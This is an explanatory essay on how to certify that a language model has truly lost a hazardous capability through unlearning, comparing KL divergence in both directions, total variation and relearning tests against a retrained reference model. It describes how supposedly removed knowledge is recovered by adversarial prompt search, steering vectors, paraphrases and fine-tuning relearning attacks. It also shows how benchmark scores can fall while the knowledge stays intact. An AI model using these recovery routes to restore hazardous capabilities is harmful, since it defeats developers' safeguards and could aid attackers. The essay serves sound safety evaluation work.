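# Which divergence should certify that a model has lost a hazardous capability

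## What does it mean to say that a model has lost a capability?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses something it learned in training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law, under which a person can demand the deletion of personal data, and to researchers who wanted to honour such demands without retraining a whole model. Developers of large language models have since applied the term to removing hazardous capabilities. Their models learn from text about viruses, toxic chemicals and software exploits, and a developer who plans to release one may want to say that it can no longer help with an attack.

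The obvious way to check a claim that a model has lost a capability is to compare it with a model that never had the capability and measure how far apart the two are. Statisticians have many measures of the gap between two probability distributions, called divergences, and two models can be close by one measure and far apart by another. The five candidates here are forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, total variation, Le Cam deficiency, and the time a model needs to relearn what it lost. It helps to define a lost capability before comparing them.

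### A model as a set of distributions

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the output is complete. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. So a model M defines a distribution M(y | x) over outputs y for each prompt x, and to anyone who can only send prompts, M is this collection of distributions.

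A model computes these distributions from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps, each making the training text slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues this training on a finished model, using a smaller, chosen set of texts. Two models with quite different weights can produce almost the same distributions, which causes much of the difficulty in certifying anything about a model.

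Many unlearning methods fine-tune a model on two sets of examples, a forget set of what it should lose and a retain set of what it should keep. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced one such method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes layer by layer as it reads. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a large vector in a fixed random direction, so that later layers can extract little useful information from them. On harmless text, training keeps the activations close to those of the original model. Training minimises L_forget + α · L_retain, where each term is the average squared distance between the activations and their target, and α sets the weight given to the harmless text. For biology, the forget set was a collection of research papers and the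 retain set was Wikipedia text, because retain examples too close to the hazardous subject could reteach it to the model.

That recipe does not include a model that never learned the capability. Such a model is called the reference model, R, and is trained from scratch on the training data D with the forget set F removed (D∖F). The model under test is the candidate, M. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for hazardous biology, using models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens with and without a filter on the text. One run took about 15,600 hours of GPU time, and those models are small by commercial standards. Where a second run is too expensive, *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the use of the term "machine unlearning", accepts a stand-in, provided that whoever uses it states what it approximates. The stand-in could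 be a smaller retraining study or the last copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set.

A model that never saw a fact guesses when asked about it. *SHRED* (2026) gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark built on facts about invented authors. When asked for Rajeev Majumdar's birth date, the original model correctly answers June 9, 1951. The retrained reference, which never saw the date, answers August 12, 1971, with no sign of doubt. After one unlearning method the model refuses to answer, and after another it prints a Cyrillic token about sixty times. Both responses withhold the date, but neither resembles the output of a model that never learned it.

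### Suppression, removal and three attackers

A capability is suppressed when the model no longer shows it by default. Removal is stricter and requires that nobody can recover the capability from the weights within a stated budget of effort. The definition must include the budget because anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything.

Writers define the loss of a capability differently. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" to mean taking examples out of the training data, whatever the model can do afterwards. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as "erased" if no prompt, password or other trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed. RMU meets that criterion, even though light fine-tuning can recover some of the knowledge. It does not yet count as removal under the stricter definition.

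Sometimes a capability can be recovered without training the tested model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) had an auxiliary model unlearn a different set of facts, measured how its activations shifted, and used that shift to build a correction (a "steering vector"). Adding the correction to the tested model's activations while it ran brought back facts it had supposedly forgotten. The paper suggests that unlearning may be closer to suppression than to removal.

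Whether a capability counts as lost therefore depends on who is trying to use it. Three attackers cover most cases.

The ordinary user types a plain question and reads the answer. Standard benchmark scores describe this person's experience and not much else.

The adversarial prompter also has only the prompt box, but tries harder: rewording, translating, pasting in solved examples, using a program to search for strings that break the model's defences, or drawing thousands of samples and keeping the best. Getting a model to show a capability by such means, without training, is called elicitation. O'Brien and colleagues put sixteen solved questions before the real one. Li and colleagues ran an automatic search called GCG against a 34-billion-parameter model. The search uses the model's gradients, but it produces a string of text that anyone could paste. It broke the original model in under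 50 steps, but drew only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours of computing. That is encouraging, but it rests on two questions and one search method, and Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which a paraphrase, a change of language or a jailbreak prompt recovered supposedly forgotten content.

The weight holder has the model's files. This attacker can do everything the adversarial prompter can, and can also edit activations, as in the steering experiment, or fine-tune the weights to bring the capability back, which is a relearning attack. A developer who publishes weights gives everyone this access, and a company that sells fine-tuning as a service gives its customers part of it. Li and colleagues left relearning out of their threat model, reasoning that a company serving a closed model can always apply unlearning as the last step. When the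 weights are published, an attacker can fine-tune the model after unlearning, which often restores capabilities that looked gone.

### Four choices behind every certificate

A removal certificate consists of a measured quantity, a threshold, and the statement about attackers that follows if the quantity meets the threshold. Yoon and colleagues give a general form for the part about measurement. Training involves chance (the order of the data, the starting weights), so training on D∖F yields a random model, Θ_ref. Unlearning yields another, Θ′. Unlearning is exact if the two have the same probability distribution, and approximate if

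Dist(law of Θ′, law of Θ_ref) ≤ τ

for some chosen divergence Dist and tolerance τ. One popular version, borrowed from the theory of data privacy, requires that for every set S of outcomes

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_ref ∈ S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one than under the other.

In practice, a developer has one M and at best one or two versions of R. The comparison then usually moves from distributions over models to distributions over outputs, M(y | x) against R(y | x), on some chosen prompts, which the definition allows. With so few models, part of any gap is noise, because two training runs on D∖F with different random seeds would give slightly different outputs. A threshold of zero would therefore fail even a second model trained the same way as R.

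Turning the form into a certificate requires choosing a reference, an object to compare (outputs, internal representations or weights), a measure and an attacker. Yoon and colleagues require a reference but leave the object and the measure open. Their definition doesn't mention an attacker, who comes in only with their advice that evaluators should also try to recover what the model forgot. This omission is serious for safety, because the same τ on the same outputs can provide a lot of assurance against an ordinary user and almost none against someone who has the weights. A bound on the weights supports a different kind of guarantee, which may carry over to later fine-tuning.

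Published tests vary a good deal on all four.

| Test | Reference | Object compared | Measure | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, by Li and colleagues | None; chance accuracy stands in | Answers, plus activations | Accuracy | User of an online service |
| TOFU, as Yoon and colleagues describe it | Model retrained without the forget set | Probabilities of right and wrong answers | Two-sample test on their ratio | None named; plain prompts |
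| Filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues | Unfiltered model, and chance | Answers after an attack | Accuracy | Weight holder, up to 10,000 training steps |
| Relearning test in *SHRED* | Model retrained without the forget set | Answers after 200 training steps | Rise in score | Weight holder with 40 of the forgotten examples |

The RMU row includes activations because Li and colleagues wanted to check for knowledge that the model's answers might not show. They used half the questions to train a simple linear classifier to identify the right choice from the activations at each layer, and it did only slightly better than chance on the other half. The failure of one simple classifier is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it may seem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which alters only three layers, may obscure the knowledge more than it removes it.

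### Deleting data and losing a capability

Suppose M matches R perfectly. Does M then lack the capability? Only if R does.

Yoon and colleagues want to keep the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified dataset. On that reading, unlearning is a separate matter from what the model can do afterwards. If the rest of the data contains the same information, in a paraphrase or from an independent source, then R can answer the question, and a correctly unlearned M should be able to answer it too. A goal like "forget how to help with bombs" is different, because somebody has to decide as a matter of policy where chemistry ends and bomb-making begins. The definition can also require a model to lose a general skill. If a developer trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and now has to delete them, making the model refuse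 the original problems is not enough. The model must also lose the skill it gained from the traces, because R, trained without them, would lack it.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how often models can reproduce passages whose exact text has been removed from their training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. Then they deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Some passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some survived as shorter fragments, and some were predictable, such as counting sequences. A stricter filter, which also deleted partial matches, reduced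 the share to about 1%.

The loss of exact wording is easier to check than the loss of a skill, because a program can search for a string, and a skill has no fixed wording. Bogen and colleagues observe that one can delete a particular paper on designing viruses, but that there is no definite item to delete when the model has assembled a pattern from many sources. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, raise the same worry about chemistry and cybersecurity, where a model may rebuild a forgotten procedure by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. A prompt can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues generated test questions from 1,000 abstracts of hazardous-biology papers, and their filtered models performed well when given the abstract with the question.

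The choice of F therefore matters a great deal, and no ready-made F exists for hazards. Hazardous knowledge overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining text, as *ICCU* (2026) notes of the questions in Li and colleagues' benchmark. *SHRED* notes that the forget texts released with that benchmark do not cover every concept it tests. One response is to filter broadly. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the hazardous documents in their test sets, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless, and it removed over 8% of the pretraining documents. A broad filter makes it more certain that R lacks the hazardous knowledge, but it may also make R a poor standard for what M should keep.

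For a safety certificate, it seems best to treat R as a standard of incapacity and to drop any claim about the influence of particular data. The argument is then that R cannot do the dangerous thing, and that M is close enough to R that M cannot do it either. A divergence is evidence only of closeness, so R's incapacity must be shown separately, through tests of R by the same attackers that the certificate names. A large distance from R does not prove that M is dangerous, because a model that answers every biology question with gibberish is also far from R but is useless to an attacker.

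### WMDP and what a chance score shows

Much of the experimental evidence uses one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) from Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them, at a cost of over $200,000, to test knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge without revealing the hazardous knowledge itself. A question might cover a precursor or component of something dangerous. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and later tested a model on them before and after unlearning. Both times, the scores were similar to those on the public questions, which is decent support for using the public questions as a proxy.

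The grader counts the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam across 57 subjects, fell by one point.

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may have the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan. They read a low score as a sign that the model likely lacks the knowledge, but a score can fall while the knowledge remains. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), a method that redirects activations while the model runs lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47% without changing any weights. Everything the model had learned was still in the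 file, and anyone with the weights could run the model without the redirection.

A model that lacks the hazardous knowledge should be expected to score above 25%, because some WMDP questions are harmless. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous. A model that originally scored 58% and lost only the dangerous knowledge would still get 58% of those 20 right, plus a quarter of the other 108 by guessing, for about 30% overall. If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%.

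Other questions can be guessed from their answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology set, and that three language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. Removing those 405 leaves 868 "robust" questions. They also ran a version with no options in the prompt, where the grader compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer's text.

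| Model of O'Brien and colleagues | All biology questions | 405 guessable | 868 robust | No options shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

The strongly filtered model is a real R, trained from scratch on text without the flagged documents, and it scores 40%. It falls to the level of guessing only when the answer options are removed. A candidate that scored 25% on the full biology set would therefore be doing worse than a model that never learned the material, which suggests interference with its answering more than simple ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues come close to demonstrating this directly. They took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text. The resulting model scored lower on the robust questions than the filtered models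 did, but it still had the knowledge, and further training on plain Wikipedia text soon undid the effect.

### One question, two models

An invented example makes the measures easier to compare. Suppose a hazardous question has a short answer that a grader can check, and that R answers it correctly with probability 0.001 and M with probability 0.01. R is correct only by luck, when it happens to guess the right answer among many plausible wrong ones.

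A grader who checks only each model's most probable answer will very likely mark both wrong. An ordinary user who asks M once gets a wrong answer 99 times in 100. An adversarial prompter who draws 1,000 samples can expect about ten correct answers from M and one from R. These answers help only if the prompter can recognise them, which is easy for code that either runs or fails and hard for a laboratory step that takes weeks to try. The two probabilities are very weak evidence of what a weight holder could recover. M's 0.01 could come from slightly luckier guessing than R's, or it could be the only visible sign of intact knowledge that a few steps of fine-tuning would make usable again.

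## Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

The KL divergence compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The average needs a supply of outputs, and either model can provide it. So there are two KL divergences between a candidate M and a reference R:

- forward KL: KL(R‖M) = Σ R(y) · ln[R(y) / M(y)]
- reverse KL: KL(M‖R) = Σ M(y) · ln[M(y) / R(y)]

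Each sum runs over every output y that could follow a given prompt, and the natural logarithm makes the units nats. Both divergences are zero when the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. When they are positive, their values can differ greatly, most of all on outputs that one model gives and the other almost never does, such as a hazardous answer that R lacks the knowledge to give.

Papers use "forward KL" for different directions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) and *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding, 2026) follow the convention above, with the target first in forward KL. But in the unlearning method MDU, "forward KL" means the divergence with the trained model first. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026), which aims to improve on MDU, replaces "forward"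 and "reverse" with "anchor-first" and "anchor-last", where the anchor is the target distribution. A certificate that specifies a forward KL below 0.01 is therefore ambiguous unless it also states the order of the arguments.

### One question in both directions

Take the invented question again, which R answers correctly with probability 0.001 and M with probability 0.01. A grader sorts every output into right or wrong, so each sum has two terms:

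KL(R‖M) = 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.99) = −0.00230 + 0.00904 = 0.0067

KL(M‖R) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.0141

These differ by a factor of about two, and both look negligible. Other pairs of probabilities separate them much more.

| Chance that R is right | Chance that M is right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.0141 |
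| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.105 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 1.06 | 0.105 |

Forward KL weights the hazardous answer by R's probability of giving it, so an answer that R gives once in a million tries has almost no weight, and its term is slightly negative. The positive part comes entirely from the harmless answers, which M gives a little less often because some of its probability goes to the hazardous answer. If R never gives the hazardous answer, M gives it with probability m, and the models otherwise agree, then forward KL equals ln[1/(1 − m)], which is close to m when m is small. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan derive the same expression for a model that puts part of its probability in a region where its target has none. Forward KL is practically the same whether R gives the hazardous answer once in a million tries or once in a trillion.

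Estimating forward KL from samples has the same weakness. The samples come from R, and 10,000 of them would have a 99% chance of not including the hazardous answer.

Reverse KL weights each log ratio by M's probability. If M gives the hazardous answer a probability of 0.1 and R gives it one in a million, the log ratio is 11.5, so that answer adds 1.15 nats. The other answers bring the total down to 1.06. If R's probability is one in a trillion, the total rises to 2.4, and if it is zero, the divergence is infinite. Khalafi and colleagues state that reverse KL is finite only if the comparison distribution gives some probability to everything the model can produce. Language models nearly always meet this condition, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero value. Exact zeros come from rounding or from software that samples only from the most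 likely tokens. An evaluator should therefore use the untruncated probabilities. Otherwise, M could fail because of a harmless word that R's sampling settings excluded.

The last row of the table swaps the models, so R can do something that M has lost, and forward KL is larger than reverse KL. Forward KL is therefore the better check on whether M kept the abilities it should have kept. With a hazardous capability, the worry is that M has an ability that R lacks, and reverse KL is the better check for that.

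Neither direction of the KL divergence measures how dangerous a model is. Suppose M refuses to answer with probability 0.999, R refuses with probability 0.001, and both have the same distribution over answers when they don't refuse. Both divergences are then 6.9 nats, more than six times the reverse KL of the model that gives the hazardous answer one time in ten.

### What a small value rules out

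Suppose a certificate requires a KL divergence below 0.01 nats, and R gives the hazardous answer once in a million tries. M could then give it up to about 1% of the time if the certificate uses forward KL, or about 0.16% if it uses reverse KL. The reverse bound is tighter, but an adversarial prompter who draws 1,000 samples could still expect one or two hazardous answers, and M could be almost 1,600 times as likely as R to give one. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay below the threshold even when the ratio between the two probabilities is very large, if the answer is rare enough. Max divergence limits the ratio itself. Pinsker's inequality turns a bound on KL in either direction into a bound on total variation.

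These numbers come from outputs that a grader has already sorted into right and wrong. An evaluator can instead compute the divergence over the full text. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give a formula that connects the two when outputs fall into separate groups. If M gives a right answer with probability m, it reads

KL(M‖R) = (KL of right against wrong) + m · (KL among right answers) + (1 − m) · (KL among wrong answers).

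No term can be negative, so the full divergence is at least as large as the graded one. A bound on the full divergence therefore covers every possible way of grading. The drawback is that the last term counts harmless differences in full, since M and R may word their wrong answers differently, as two models trained with different random seeds would. An evaluator who wants to tolerate these differences needs a looser threshold, which also leaves more room for the hazardous answer.

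### Tokens and prompts

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the KL divergence of a whole output is a sum over positions:

KL(M‖R) = Σ over t of the average of KL( M(next token | text so far) ‖ R(next token | text so far) ),

where M writes the text so far. In forward KL, R writes it. If R would never begin a synthesis route, the forward sum gives almost no weight to what the two models would write in the middle of one. M may be able to finish a route that somebody else has started, and forward KL would barely change.

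Experimenters often instead compare the models token by token on a fixed text, such as the stored answers in a forget set. This takes little compute, but the result is not the KL divergence in either direction, because neither model generated the text.

Output length also matters. Even a small average of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 200-token answer, about as much as the reverse KL in the second row of the table. The average is more misleading when the difference is concentrated in one token. In a 500-token protocol, the models might differ only at a temperature or a quantity, with a divergence of 1.06 nats at that token, and the average would be about 0.002 nats per token. A certificate that reports a per-token average should also give the length of the outputs and the largest divergence at any single token.

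Averages over prompts have the same problem, and here the attacker chooses the prompt. If M and R agree exactly on 999 prompts and have a reverse KL of 1.06 on one other, the mean over the thousand is about 0.001, far below the 0.0141 of the running example, even though an attacker needs only that one prompt.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measured how much remaining knowledge a test misses when it asks each question in only one wording. It used accuracy rather than KL, but a KL test has the same problem. The researchers wrote 15 paraphrases of each question in a forget set of historical facts and asked each paraphrase both alone and after three solved questions on other topics. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Compared with asking each question once, this raised the measured share of facts that models still knew by up to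 43 percentage points, with the largest rise for RMU. Part of the rise comes from giving a model more chances, since the original model's score also rose by 31 points, but an attacker would have those chances too.

A maximum over prompts is the obvious alternative to a mean. Nobody can compute it over all possible prompts, so in practice evaluators take the maximum over the prompts they tested.

### High loss on the forget set

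Both divergences need a reference model. Many unlearning methods, and much of the reporting on them, rely instead on the forget-set loss, −ln M(y | x), where y is the text the model should unlearn. This loss takes much less computation, and a high value means that M assigns y a low probability.

In the running example, the loss is 4.6 for M and 6.9 for R. Suppose more unlearning raises M's loss to 6.9 as well. M then gives the right answer, in that exact wording, as rarely as R does. But the loss would be the same whether the probability moved to wrong guesses like R's or to the same answer in different words.

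An average over the forget set can also mislead, because a single passage can raise it substantially. Khalafi and colleagues, who work on image generators, write one version of unlearning as a constraint that the KL divergence from the unwanted data to the model must be at least some number b. Apart from a constant, that divergence is the average forget loss. If this is the only constraint, a model can satisfy it by making just one of 100 hazardous passages extremely improbable. If the loss on that passage rises by 500 nats and the other 99 losses stay the same, the average rises by 5. A model can't get close to a good reference this way, which is a reason to prefer measuring closeness to a good reference over distance from bad data.

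There is also no natural point at which to stop. A common method called GradDiff minimises (retain loss) − ρ · (forget loss), where ρ sets how hard it pushes. With ρ = 0 this is ordinary training on the retained data, so the retrained model is already the solution. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked out exactly where any positive ρ leads in linear regression. For a single forgotten example, let e be the retrained model's error on it. GradDiff ends up away from the retrained model's prediction by

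s / (1 − s) · e, where s = ρk/n.

n is the number of training examples, and k, the leverage, measures how far the prediction moves when the model trains on that example. At s = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, the error is 43% larger than the retrained model's, and it grows without limit as s approaches 1. So a higher forget loss can mean that the method has gone past the retrained model, which happens sooner for a distinctive example (large k).

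They then tested whether matching the loss fixes the problem. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, chose 200 of its 4,000 training images at random as the forget set, and retrained a network without them. They tuned six unlearning methods until each one's forget loss was within about 10% of the retrained network's, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives four of the six. Gradient ascent raises the forget loss and has no retain term. IMU does the same but weights each image by an estimate of its influence. SimNPO resembles GradDiff but gives less weight to images whose loss is already high.

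| Network | Forget loss | Forward KL from the retrained network | Accuracy on forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.173 | 0 | 94.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.176 | 0.053 | 90.4% |
| GradDiff | 0.172 | 0.057 | 96.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.171 | 0.075 | 95.8% |
| IMU | 0.178 | 0.106 | 97.2% |

At almost the same loss, the largest divergence is twice the smallest. IMU classifies more of the forgotten images correctly than the retrained network does, but its average loss is the same because its few mistakes are very confident. A standard privacy test, which uses the loss to predict whether an image was in the training data, did about as well as guessing on all six methods, so it would not have detected the difference.

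The spread across seeds is too large to distinguish SimNPO from GradDiff by KL. Yet their accuracies lie on opposite sides of the retrained network's, so matching KL doesn't determine how a model behaves either. Retraining a second network with a different seed would help show how much of the 0.05 is noise.

The result was more pronounced in a harder version, where the forget set was every example of one digit. Four methods all reached zero accuracy on that digit, with losses between 4.37 and 4.40, but the distance between their raw output scores and the retrained network's varied about 58-fold. SimNPO came closest to the retrained network, mainly because it continued training on the other nine digits. At its default settings, the forgetting part of its loss had almost no effect.

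These results come from a network of 19,090 parameters. They prove that models with matched loss can behave differently, but not how large the effect is in a language model. Zhao and colleagues also tested their leverage scores on a one-billion-parameter language model, using the TOFU benchmark. The scores only weakly predicted which forgotten examples would end up furthest from retraining, with rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.29, and did not predict the size of the gap.

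### The divergence as a training loss

A divergence can also be the loss that training minimises, measured between the model's output on forget-set questions and a target distribution that the model should imitate. Garber and Tirer point out that both directions of KL have the same single minimum, where the model matches the target. The choice can still affect the trained model, because real training stops short of that minimum and each divergence has a different gradient, which sets the size and direction of each step.

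Their own experiments use masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. The target, or anchor, is a frozen copy of the model that sees blanks where the question should be. Let q be the probability that the trained model gives to a memorised token, and p the anchor's probability for it. If the other tokens share the rest equally, the pull on the memorised token's score is

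- for KL(anchor‖model): q − p
- for KL(model‖anchor): q(1 − q) · ln[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

When the model is nearly certain of a token, the factor 1 − q brings the gradient of KL(model‖anchor) close to zero. With q = 0.999, a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens and a uniform anchor, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is 0.999 for KL(anchor‖model) and 0.019 for KL(model‖anchor).

Memorised tokens do sit in that region. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on TOFU, 77% of the 7,211 positions that Garber and Tirer probed had a q above 0.99. They ran unlearning twice, changing only the direction of the KL. After nine passes through the data, 18.8% of positions were still above 0.99 with KL(model‖anchor), compared with 0.9% with KL(anchor‖model). The curves had flattened by then, so more training would probably not have closed the gap. This is the cleanest evidence available here that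 direction matters in training.

The same two formulas give the opposite ranking when the answer is already rare. With p at one in a million and q at 0.01, the gradient on the answer's logit is 0.010 for KL(anchor‖model) and 0.091 for KL(model‖anchor). KL(anchor‖model) is better for suppressing an answer that the model is sure of, while KL(model‖anchor) is better for reducing the small probability that remains. Certification is mostly about that remaining probability, so it is consistent to train with the first and certify with the second.

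The finished method, EMDU, also hides the whole answer from the anchor. In MDU, some words of the answer could stay visible to the anchor, which could then guess the rest, so the target leaked the answer. Garber and Tirer scored each version by how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the output. On forgotten questions, MDU scored 0.113. Reversing the KL alone lowered this to 0.031, and hiding the answer alone lowered it to 0.032, so either change was enough for forgetting. The versions differed much more on questions the model should still answer, where the score before unlearning was 0.808. Reversing the KL alone gave 0.644, hiding the answer alone gave 0.409, and EMDU, with both changes, gave 0.802. However, each version had its own learning rate and training length, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the KL direction as the nine-pass comparison does.

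It is unknown whether EMDU's forgetting lasts. Garber and Tirer found that it held up well across paraphrased questions, output settings and random seeds, but none of those checks involved an attacker who retrains the weights.

### JensUn and relearning

Singh and colleagues did test relearning. Their method, JensUn, replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, take the average A of two distributions P and Q, and then

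JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖A) + ½ KL(Q‖A).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric, so it has no direction. It can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because the average of P and Q always gives an outcome at least half as much probability as P or Q does. JensUn minimises the JSD between the model's output and the words "No idea" on forget-set questions, and between the model's output and the original model's output on retain-set questions.

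The argument for it again concerns gradients. Let q now be the probability the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The total size of the gradient on the model's scores is 2(1 − q) for KL(target‖model) and q(1 − q) · ln[(1 + q)/q] for JSD. At the start the model is unlikely to refuse, so q is small. At q = 0.001 the KL gradient is 2.0 and the JSD gradient is 0.007. The retain term has no gradient yet because the model hasn't changed. Singh and colleagues argue that KL therefore begins with a large, unopposed change that permanently damages the model, while JSD begins with small changes that the retain term can counter as they happen.

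They made a 3-billion-parameter model unlearn 100 facts about lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. Then they fine-tuned it for 600 steps, either on 200 unrelated facts or on the 400 retain-set questions, which cover neighbouring topics. The figures are the percentages of the 100 facts that the model could still give under at least one wording. Before unlearning, it could give 76%.

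| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL to a refusal | 200 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| KL to a refusal | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| RMU | 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |

KL and JensUn look the same before relearning but are very different afterwards, even though neither fine-tuning set contained any of the forgotten facts. JensUn also resisted relearning when the attacker had some of the forget set. After 1,000 steps of training on two of the five topics, the model could give 9 of the 60 facts from the other three.

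It is less clear that the choice of divergence explains JensUn's results. JensUn used more than three times the KL method's learning rate and twice its weight on the forget term. Singh and colleagues tuned the methods separately, which is fair for finding the best recipe but makes it hard to tell why it works best. The gradient formulas don't explain the effect of the extra steps either. Near the end of training, when q approaches 1, the KL gradient is still almost three times the JSD gradient, yet doubling the number of steps helped only JensUn. RMU, which uses no divergence between outputs, was also about as robust against training on the retain set as the 200-step version of JensUn. Running the KL method with JensUn's learning rate and weights, and JensUn with the KL method's, would help settle the question.

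Garber and Tirer recommend the target-first KL because its gradient is strong from the first step, and Singh and colleagues reject it for the same reason. The two papers use different models, targets and starting points, so both may be right about their own case. But their disagreement suggests that we shouldn't expect one divergence to be the best training loss in every case.

Work on image generators provides similar evidence. In *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget visual concepts using several f-divergences, a family that includes KL and total variation. The usual loss in their setting is a squared error derived from KL. The squared Hellinger distance multiplies the gradient of this loss by e^(−error), which reduces the influence of extreme examples, while χ², another f-divergence, multiplies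 it by e^(error). They report that Hellinger consistently performed better than the usual loss across several scenarios.

The distributions in that work are Gaussians with the same spread, so every f-divergence increases with the distance between the two centres. All the divergences would therefore rank candidate models in the same order, and a certifier could use any of them with a suitable threshold. They still behaved differently as training losses, so a good result in training is no evidence that a divergence measures the loss of a capability better than the others.

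### Certifying a model that refuses

The unlearned language models in these experiments would do badly if their full outputs were compared with R's. EMDU's models gave an empty answer to 72% of forgotten questions in one case and 99% in the other, and JensUn trains its model to answer "No idea". A retrained reference would more likely guess, as in the TOFU birth-date example. KL over the full text would therefore be large in both directions for the JensUn model, although that model resisted relearning best in its experiment.

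An evaluator can avoid this by first grading outputs as hazardous or harmless and then computing the divergence on the grades, but the resulting bound holds only for that grader. Empty answers, refusals and wrong guesses all count as harmless. If a model never gives the hazardous answer, and R from the running example guesses it once in a thousand tries, the reverse KL is 0.001 nats and the model passes easily. The forward KL is infinite because R sometimes gives an answer that the model never gives, so a certificate based on forward KL would reject the safest possible model.

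## What does a small total variation distance rule out?

The total variation distance (TV) between two models on a prompt is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(M, R) = max over events E of |M(E) − R(E)| = ½ Σ |M(y) − R(y)|

An event is any set of outputs, such as all the correct answers. The sum on the right runs over single outputs. It gives the same number because the event with the largest gap contains exactly the outputs that M gives more often than R. M's surplus on those outputs equals its shortfall on all the others, so the sum counts the gap twice, and the ½ corrects for that. TV is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1. In the running example, R answers a hazardous question correctly with probability 0.001 and M with probability 0.01, so TV is 0.009 once a grader sorts the outputs into right and wrong.

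TV also measures how well anyone could tell the models apart from one output. Suppose a fair coin decides whether M or R generates the output, and a judge has to guess which model it was. If the judge guesses M when the output belongs to the event with the largest gap, and R otherwise, the guess is right with probability ½ + TV/2, which is 50.45% at a TV of 0.009. No other test of a single output can do better, including tests not yet invented, and this is the main attraction of TV for a certificate.

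A limit on TV also limits expected harm. Let L(y) be the harm that output y does, on any scale from 0 to B. Then

(average harm from M) − (average harm from R) = Σ [M(y) − R(y)] · L(y) ≤ B · TV(M, R).

The inequality follows from dropping the outputs that M gives less often than R, which only lower the sum, and replacing L(y) by B for the rest. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, M in the running example adds at most 0.9 to the expected harm per answer. But B must be at least as large as the harm of the worst output. If one answer could do a million times the harm of a minor nuisance, the same TV allows extra expected harm per answer equal to that of 9,000 minor nuisances.

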